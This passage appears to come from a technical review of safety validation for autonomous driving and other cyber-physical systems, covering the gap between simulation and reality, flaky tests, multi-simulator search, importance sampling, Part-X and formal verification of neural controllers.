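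Simulated and real results agreed in three of the six cases. Simulation raised a false alarm about the end-to-end system in the hard scenario and understated the danger in the other two cases. Because the same network looked too dangerous in one scenario and too safe in another, no general correction, such as assuming that the simulator always overstates the danger, would have fixed the results.

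The false alarm probably came from the simulated images, which looked very different from the real photographs the network had learned from. They scored 0.21 for scenes with obstacles on SSIM, a common measure of image similarity where 1 means identical. The network still failed when a real car drove with simulated images, but it succeeded when the same car used mixed-reality images, which scored 0.93.

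The opposite result in the new room is harder to explain. The paper suggests that the simulator's static visuals didn't reproduce the change of surroundings that impaired the network in reality. But the simulated images should have been unfamiliar to the network in both rooms, so this doesn't explain why it worked adequately with them in the new one. An easier track may be part of the reason.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the experimenters bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, so the failures had come from perception, which the simulator made too easy. An ACC simulation that feeds the exact gap to the controller has the same weakness, so it can't reveal a collision that begins with a radar detecting the lead car too late.

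The experimenters also measured the distance between paths with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end system in the hard scenario, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. For the modular system, it was 1.37 metres in simulation with normal perception and 0.25 metres with exact obstacle positions.

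With so few runs, some of these comparisons are uncertain. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in reality and in simulation, a split as uneven as four failures to none would still occur about 8% of the time. The exact match between mixed reality and reality in the same scenario is also partly luck, since two sets of eight runs with a true failure rate of 50% would have the same number of failures only about 20% of the time.

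### How the car itself differed

In 95 further runs, the experimenters compared how the real and simulated cars moved, mostly by sending both the same commands. The simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 metres in either direction. The real car's turning radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The paper suggests that the simulator was calibrated on right turns only.

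Some other results are doubtful. In tests with constant throttle, the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further than the real one in three seconds but had a 70% lower average speed, which is impossible if both figures cover the same three seconds.

The paper also reports that vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed over 90% of the error in the car's path. The same physical car drove in both the vehicle-in-the-loop and real-world tests, so this result mainly shows that the car responds consistently to the same commands. In braking, vehicle-in-the-loop testing was less accurate than simulation. The real car took 18 centimetres to stop, the simulated car about 2 centimetres less, and the car in the loop about 5 centimetres more.

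The car was small, the tracks were simple and the simulator's images were not photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in an industrial test. The experimenters expect similar problems with full-size cars and better simulators, but to a different degree. Their results show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often a car maker should expect them.

### The same test in another simulator

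Researchers can learn something about a simulator's reliability without a real vehicle by running the same test in another simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) show a lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG, so at least one of the simulators must be wrong about what a real car would do.

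Simulators seem to disagree most near the limit of what a controller can do. Before their main experiment, Sorokin and colleagues ran three lane-keeping systems on 16 roads with gentler bends, ten times each. No system failed in any simulator. A guided search soon moves on from such roads and mostly tests sharp bends, where the simulators disagree.

### The same test, run twice

Simulated tests can also be flaky, meaning that the same test gives different results on different runs. One cause is timing. If an image reaches the controller slightly late, the command is also late and the car ends up in a slightly different position. The feedback loop can then amplify this difference until the outcome changes. Bugs in the simulator and its rendering engine also contribute to flakiness.

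Estimates of how many simulated driving tests are flaky, meaning that they can pass on one run and fail on another, vary widely. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found that a third of its driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure.

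The second project discarded its flaky tests, which gives a cleaner dataset but may also remove tests that would be useful to an engineer. For example, a test may be flaky because the car passes a bend with only 2 centimetres to spare, so small variations can make it fail the next time.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied how flakiness affects randomised test algorithms. A search should suffer because some runs will fail by chance. Suppose the car passes every test by an average of 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre between runs. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of runs fail by chance. That is about seven failures in 300 runs, and a search would stop at the first.

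An engineer can check for chance failures by running each failing test again. In this example, one extra simulation per failing test would expose almost 98% of them. But an engineer who requires a test to fail every time will also reject real problems. A car that leaves the road in 90% of runs on a certain bend has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row.

Repeating passing tests takes much longer than repeating failing ones because there are many more of them. Amini and colleagues therefore examined whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer reruns. Rerunning tests does not help with an error that occurs in every run, such as the simulated Donkey Car's wrong turning radius.

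### Searching in two simulators at once

Using several simulators can expose errors that only one of them makes. Sorokin and colleagues built MultiSim, a search tool that tests every road in two simulators. It looks for roads that differ from earlier ones, give similar results in both simulators, and make the car stray far from the lane centre in each. A test counts as a failure if the car deviates by more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

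The experiment used three neural lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2, a vision transformer (ViT) and TCP, which also uses a planned path. Sorokin and colleagues ran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and called a failure valid if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator.

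More than half of the failures found by an ordinary search therefore did not carry over reliably to the other simulators. This fits the idea that searches find failures caused by flaws in the simulator they use, but the experiment did not include random sampling for comparison, so it cannot show how much the search's guidance contributes.

An older method called digital siblings reached 65%. It searches in two simulators separately, then runs each one's tests in the other and keeps the failures that occur in both. Most of the improvement thus comes from checking failures in a second simulator, which an engineer can do after any search. Building the comparison into the search added only five percentage points on average. (The abstract gives MultiSim's improvement over single simulators as 66%, but 70% is only 49% higher than 47%.)

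The best pair of simulators depended on the controller. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for the transformer, but 25% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP and 55% for DAVE-2. An engineer with a new controller wouldn't know which pair to choose.

Running two simulators also takes longer. The table shows how much of its time budget each search used, on average, before finding its first valid failure. The budget was six hours for DAVE-2 and the transformer and 3.5 hours for TCP.

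| Simulators | DAVE-2 | ViT | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG | 26% | 51% | 80% |
| Udacity | 23% | 45% | 59% |
| Donkey | 22% | 37% | 74% |
| BeamNG and Donkey | 40% | 34% | 41% |
| BeamNG and Udacity | 56% | 60% | 31% |
| Udacity and Donkey | 35% | 57% | 31% |

For DAVE-2, each simulator used alone was faster than every pair of simulators. The pairs found no more valid failures overall, but they left engineers fewer invalid ones to sort out. For TCP, the pairs were faster on average, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

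Pairing BeamNG with Udacity required a second machine, because BeamNG runs on Windows and Udacity did not work on the experimenters' Windows computer. To avoid wasted simulations, Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict on which roads the simulators would disagree. The classifier raised the median number of valid failures, but its training data came from ten earlier searches.

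"Valid" here means only that several simulators agree. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity engine and model the car as a rigid body, so they may well share errors. All the simulators could even leave out the same real effect and agree on the wrong answer. Requiring agreement also reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real failures. If only one of three simulators models an effect correctly, the engineer will discard the real failures that appear only in that simulator.

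### Better models and real hardware

A digital twin is a virtual model of one particular physical system, usually with parameters engineers have fitted to measurements. The simulated Donkey Car was a digital twin, but its left turns were still 45% too tight, so a model can be called a digital twin without being accurate. Calibration improves a twin mainly in the conditions the engineers measured, and they may have to repeat it when they change the tyres or the motor.

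Neural rendering and other generative methods are meant to make simulated sensor data look real. The survey lists 41 studies that use such methods to generate or modify content. Of these, 14 use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and six use neural rendering, which reconstructs scenes from recordings. More realistic images might well have prevented the false alarm about the end-to-end system in the hard scenario, because mixed-reality images did.

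Methods that make simulated images more realistic slow the simulation down and can introduce errors. An image generator may add an obstacle that doesn't exist or remove one that does, which would cause a false alarm or hide a failure. More realistic images also don't correct errors in how the simulated vehicle moves, such as a wrong turning radius.

Engineers can instead repeat important tests with real hardware. Mixed reality is the most promising option in the small-car experiment because it gave the right overall result in all six cases and a virtual obstacle can't damage the car. It needs a real vehicle, a tracking system and a simulator that runs in real time. The virtual obstacles also have to appear in the right place. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between real and virtual outlines was 0.81 for a single obstacle 40 centimetres away, but only 0.29 for two obstacles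 at 160 centimetres.

Physical tests are too slow for searching hundreds of inputs, so the researchers who ran the small-car experiments recommend using them to repeat critical cases from simulation. This removes false alarms. To also look for missed failures, an engineer would have to reserve some physical tests for inputs that the simulated system passed, perhaps those with the smallest margins.

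Paired tests can also correct a simulated average. The survey mentions Sim2Val, which does this with a statistical technique called control variates. Suppose the smallest gap averages 11 metres in 20 real drives and 13 metres in simulations of the same drives, but 12 metres over 1,000 simulated drives. The 20 real drives were therefore about a metre easier than usual, so a simple estimate for the real car across all 1,000 is 11 − (13 − 12) = 10 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out. But the method helps only if drives that are difficult in simulation also tend to be difficult in reality, and it can't correct the result of a single dangerous drive.

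### What regulators ask for

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation as evidence of safety has to show that the simulation is credible. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle rules, has published the NATM guidelines for doing this. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles also provides for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains, meaning the simulator and its surrounding models and software.

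Conclusions beyond the tested conditions are particularly hard to justify in falsification, because counterexamples often lie at the edge of the permitted inputs, where comparing the model with the real system is most dangerous and probably least common. For example, if a manufacturer has compared real and simulated braking on dry roads at up to 15 metres per second, it needs an argument for why the model is also accurate on a wet road at 30 metres per second.

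Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its protocol for virtual testing allows idealised perception within a specified procedure, which is reasonable for testing how a car brakes or steers once it has detected an obstacle. But a good result under such a protocol doesn't show that the car will detect the obstacle. The modular Donkey Car passed all its simulated runs in the hard scenario and failed half of the real ones because of its perception.

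The survey also raises the problem of how long such evidence remains valid. After the driving system is retrained or a sensor model is replaced, a difference between the simulation and the real system that previously had no effect can start to matter. Engineers who repair a controller by retraining it may therefore need new physical comparisons before relying on simulations of the repaired version. Repeating every comparison is expensive, and the survey calls for methods that identify which ones a change affects.

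### Other machines

Most of these measurements come from driving, where much of the gap between simulation and reality involves cameras and other road users. A chemical reactor has neither, so its simulation is more likely to be wrong about other things, such as how much more slowly a valve responds as it ages.

*SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated self-driving tests, mentions that drones behave differently in simulation than in real tests, and that their behavior also varies between simulated runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) examines test results that vary between runs for a mobile robot and for a system that assigns lifts to waiting passengers.

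The lift simulator itself is deterministic, but the dispatching software uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices, so the same passengers may get different lifts in two runs. This variation isn't a flaw in the simulation, because the software makes random choices in the real system too. Fixing the random seed would make tests repeatable, but they could miss long waits that occur only with other random choices.

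## What follows when a search finds no violation?

After a long search without a counterexample, an engineer may want to conclude that the controller is safe. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, point out that falsification methods usually can't justify this conclusion, because they give no guarantee when the simulation budget runs out. The conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

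1. The requirement covers everything that would make the system unsafe.
2. The search could generate every input that occurs in real use.
3. If one of those inputs caused a violation, the search would have found it.
4. The simulator matches the real system in every respect that affects the result.

An engineer who is 90% sure of each premise, and has independent reasons for each, should be only about 66% sure of all four.

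### Testing the premises

A search can't reveal hazards that the requirement doesn't cover, such as a cruise control braking violently every few seconds. Someone who knows the machine is more likely to notice them by looking at a few ordinary runs than by running a longer search.

Recorded data can help engineers check a search's inputs. If the search represents 50 seconds of driving with five segments, an engineer can approximate recorded drives in the same way and simulate both the originals and the approximations. A large difference in robustness means the segments are too coarse. The search may also omit some inputs, such as radar errors.

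The premise about the search is the hardest to judge. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) considers a system safe if "adequate exploration" reveals no failure, or if the probability of failure is acceptably low. Whether a search was adequate depends on how likely it was to find an existing violation, and this varies greatly even between similar controllers. GNM, for example, found a violation in 25 of 30 runs on ACC-TD3 but in only one of 30 on ACC-DDPG.

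Suppose an engineer thinks that a new controller is as likely to have a violation as not. If the search would find an existing violation in 25 of 30 runs, one failed run lowers the probability of a violation from 50% to 14%. If it would find one in only 1 of 30 runs, the probability falls only to 49%. The engineer doesn't know the search's actual success rate. They could roughly estimate it by planting a rare fault in a copy of the controller and repeating the search, but the estimate would apply only to violations like the planted one.

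Even a perfect search can't find failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as the perception failures of the small car's modular driving system.

### What random testing can show

Random testing supports a more modest conclusion, an upper limit on the violation rate. If 0.3% of drives violate the requirement, the probability that 1,000 independent random drives all pass is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. After 1,000 passes, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.3%. When N drives all pass and N is large, the limit is roughly 3/N.

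A limit of 0.3% is not very reassuring, because with 50-second drives it still allows one violation every 4.6 hours of driving. Lowering the limit to one in a million drives would require about 3 million simulations with no violations, which would take 52 days at 1.5 seconds each.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applies the same reasoning to road tests. New York's taxis had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or about one per 134 million miles. An automated car would have to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. The paper calls even this distance optimistic, because it assumes that the test miles are representative and that crashes occur independently. If one serious crash happens during the test, the required distance rises to about 636 million miles.

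The limit also applies only to the distribution the engineer sampled. Suppose a controller never fails in gentle traffic but fails in 10% of drives with hard braking. If 1% of the test drives include hard braking, the overall violation rate is 0.1%, and 1,000 test drives have a 37% chance of containing no violation. In a city where half the drives include hard braking, the same controller would fail in 5% of all drives. Sampling uniformly from the permitted accelerations doesn't solve the problem, because real drivers don't choose their accelerations uniformly.

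### Why a search doesn't measure a failure rate

A guided search concentrates on inputs with low robustness, so the proportion of simulations with violations depends on the search algorithm as well as the controller. If the search finds violations in 50 of 1,000 simulations, the system doesn't necessarily fail in 5% of real drives.

Corso and colleagues treat falsification and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, as do Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook available since 2025. Estimating that probability requires a model of how often each input occurs in the real environment, which engineers can build from data or expert knowledge.

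With such a model, importance sampling lets an engineer test difficult inputs more often and still estimate the real failure rate. The engineer draws each input x from a chosen distribution q and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution of inputs in real use. The estimator in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) divides the total weight of all failures by the number of simulations.

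Suppose the controller from the previous example goes through 1,000 simulations, half of them with hard braking:

| Type of drive | Share in real use | Share in the test | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 |
| Hard braking | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 |

Although 5% of the simulations failed, the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need more than 50,000 simulations to be as precise.

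However, a single failure in a gentle drive would triple the estimate to 0.3%, because each gentle drive has a weight of 1.98. Importance sampling works well only if the chosen distribution covers all the conditions where failures are common. It also makes a result of zero failures less informative. If all 1,000 simulations had passed, the 95% limit would be about 0.6% instead of 0.3%, because only half of them tested the gentle drives that make up almost all real driving.

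An engineer usually can't correct the results of a guided search by weighting them. In hill climbing, each input depends on the results of earlier ones, so nobody knows how likely the search was to generate it. CMA-ES draws inputs from a known normal distribution, so weighting is possible in principle, but the distribution narrows around one group of low-robustness inputs and the search rarely samples any others.

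### Estimating very rare failures

Ordinary random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of 10^−r with an error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) samples. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million simulations, or almost five years at 1.5 seconds each.

One alternative is subset simulation, which *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) lists alongside importance sampling. Suppose a tenth of random drives have a robustness below 20 metres, a tenth of those are below 10, and a tenth of those are below 0. The violation rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The algorithm estimates each fraction separately and generates new drives by varying the ones that fell below the previous level.

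With six such levels of 1,000 simulations each, about 6,000 simulations are enough to estimate a rate of one in a million, with a standard error of at least 23%. But the method relies on robustness falling gradually towards the violations. If a few violations lie among inputs with high robustness, the algorithm will probably discard that region at the first level.

When each simulation takes a long time, a surrogate can help choose the sampling distribution, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues repeatedly refit a probabilistic surrogate to search for failures and estimate their probability. They tested the method on a neural network that detects runways. If the full simulator determines which samples fail,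 an inaccurate surrogate mostly makes the estimate less precise. The more serious risk, as with ARIsTEO, is that the surrogate steers samples away from a region with failures.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee on the estimate's error for a finite number of samples. This is more useful for certification than knowing only that the estimate converges to the correct value as the number of samples grows.

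A system can pass random testing and still have failures that a guided search would find. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided methods found failures in simulations of a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none. One method, adaptive stress testing, searches for likely failures, and the other generates them with a diffusion model. An engineer who had stopped after the random tests would have had a valid upper bound on the failure rate but no example of a failure to fix.

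### Dividing up the input space

Part-X, the algorithm by Pedrielli and colleagues, estimates how much of the input space violates the requirement, even if no simulation has failed. It starts with one box that contains all permitted inputs:

1. Simulate some inputs in the box and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness, as in Bayesian optimisation.
2. If even the low end of the predictions is positive throughout the box, classify the box as safe. If even the high end is negative, classify it as violating.
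3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and repeat the process for each half, until the box is too small or the budget runs out.

Part-X keeps sampling the classified boxes and reopens one if the new results contradict its label. Using a separate model for each box also handles sudden jumps in robustness better than using one model for the whole space.

Pedrielli and colleagues compared Part-X with uniform random sampling on a simulated F-16 that had to avoid the ground for 15 seconds. The inputs were the aircraft's three initial angles, and each run had a budget of 5,000 simulations. The published volumes appear to be in cubic radians rather than shares of the input space, since the same measure exceeds 1 in other tests. The table therefore divides them by the volume of the whole input space.

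| Initial altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a violation, out of 50 | Uniform runs with a violation, out of 50 | Violating share, Part-X | Violating share, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0.038% | 0.018% |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 0.032% | 0.006% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.026% | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.024% | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003% | 0 |

At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found violations in four runs where uniform sampling found none. In the other 46 runs, an engineer could still have learned from Part-X's estimate that violations might exist.

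But the warning is not very specific, because the estimate is almost the same at 2,338.5 feet, where the aircraft probably always avoids the ground. The lowest altitude that Part-X found was already positive and rose by a tenth of a foot for each tenth of a foot added to the starting altitude. The 95% interval for the violating share includes zero at every starting altitude from 2,338 to 2,350 feet, so an engineer can't use it to distinguish the unsafe cases from the apparently safe ones. Pedrielli and colleagues leave the engineer to decide whether the estimated share is tolerable or more simulations are necessary.

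The theoretical guarantee assumes, among other things, that robustness is smooth within small regions and that the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known. The model can still miss a narrow group of violations between the sampled points, even when it assigns high confidence to the whole box.

The violating share also treats all combinations of angles as equally likely, so it is not a failure rate. A pilot may encounter the violating combinations much more or less often than their share. The number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range once makes eight boxes for three inputs but 1,024 for ten. At 30 initial simulations per box, as in the F-16 test, the ten-input case would need 30,720 simulations before any further cuts.

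### What a proof adds

Formal verification can replace the premise about the search, because a proof covers every case in a stated set. The other three premises remain.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four verification tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The time horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds, but the longest proof for a full set of starting states covers 20 seconds. The table shows some of the results, with the computing time for each proof. A dash means no published result.

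| Benchmark and horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | Proved (3.2 s) | Proved (2.9 s) | Proved (0.5 s) | Proved (0.1 s) |
| Single pendulum, 1 s | Proved (4.1 s) | Proved (0.6 s) | Proved (4.1 s) | Violated |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller, 1 s | Unknown | Proved (67 s) | Proved (825 s) | – |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | Proved (33 s) | Proved (3,466 s) | Unknown | – |
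| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |

The report lists no timeouts. It uses "unknown" when a tool finished without a proof or a counterexample, usually because its reachable sets had grown too large. Splitting the starting states into smaller boxes can help, but takes longer. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after each range of starting values was reduced to a hundredth of its width.

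Frequent commands make a proof harder because the sets of reachable states can grow at each step. One benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, has about 500 control steps in ten seconds. CORA verified it only for starting ranges 40% as wide as specified, which cover less than 3% of the original starting set. The docking benchmark remains unsolved mainly because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's distance from the target.

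Engineers can also train a controller to be easier to verify. In a navigation task, verification with CORA took 412 seconds for an ordinary controller, trained on single states, and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states.

The proof for the cruise control is weaker than four successes suggest. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, with the lead car travelling about 2 metres per second faster. The lead car is then commanded to decelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the ego car ignored the lead car and held its speed, the gap would still be about 67 metres after five seconds, above the required 52 metres. The ego car would break the rule only between the sixth and seventh second. The proof therefore shows that the network doesn't accelerate dangerously in the first five seconds, but it doesn't show that the network brakes when it has to.

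The tools disagreed about the single pendulum because they verified different models. In the benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Immrax can handle only a controller that responds continuously, and with this change, a simulated pendulum failed to reach the safe range in time. The other three tools modelled the updates as specified and proved the controller safe. (Immrax's result for a second benchmark, attitude control, is unclear, since the report's table lists a violation but the text describes a proof.)

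Both verdicts can be correct, each for its own model, as with the linear and nonlinear car models in *NNV*. The real controller and pendulum might match neither model, for example if commands arrive late or the pendulum is heavier than assumed. To cover such differences, an engineer has to include them in the model as ranges of values, which makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder.
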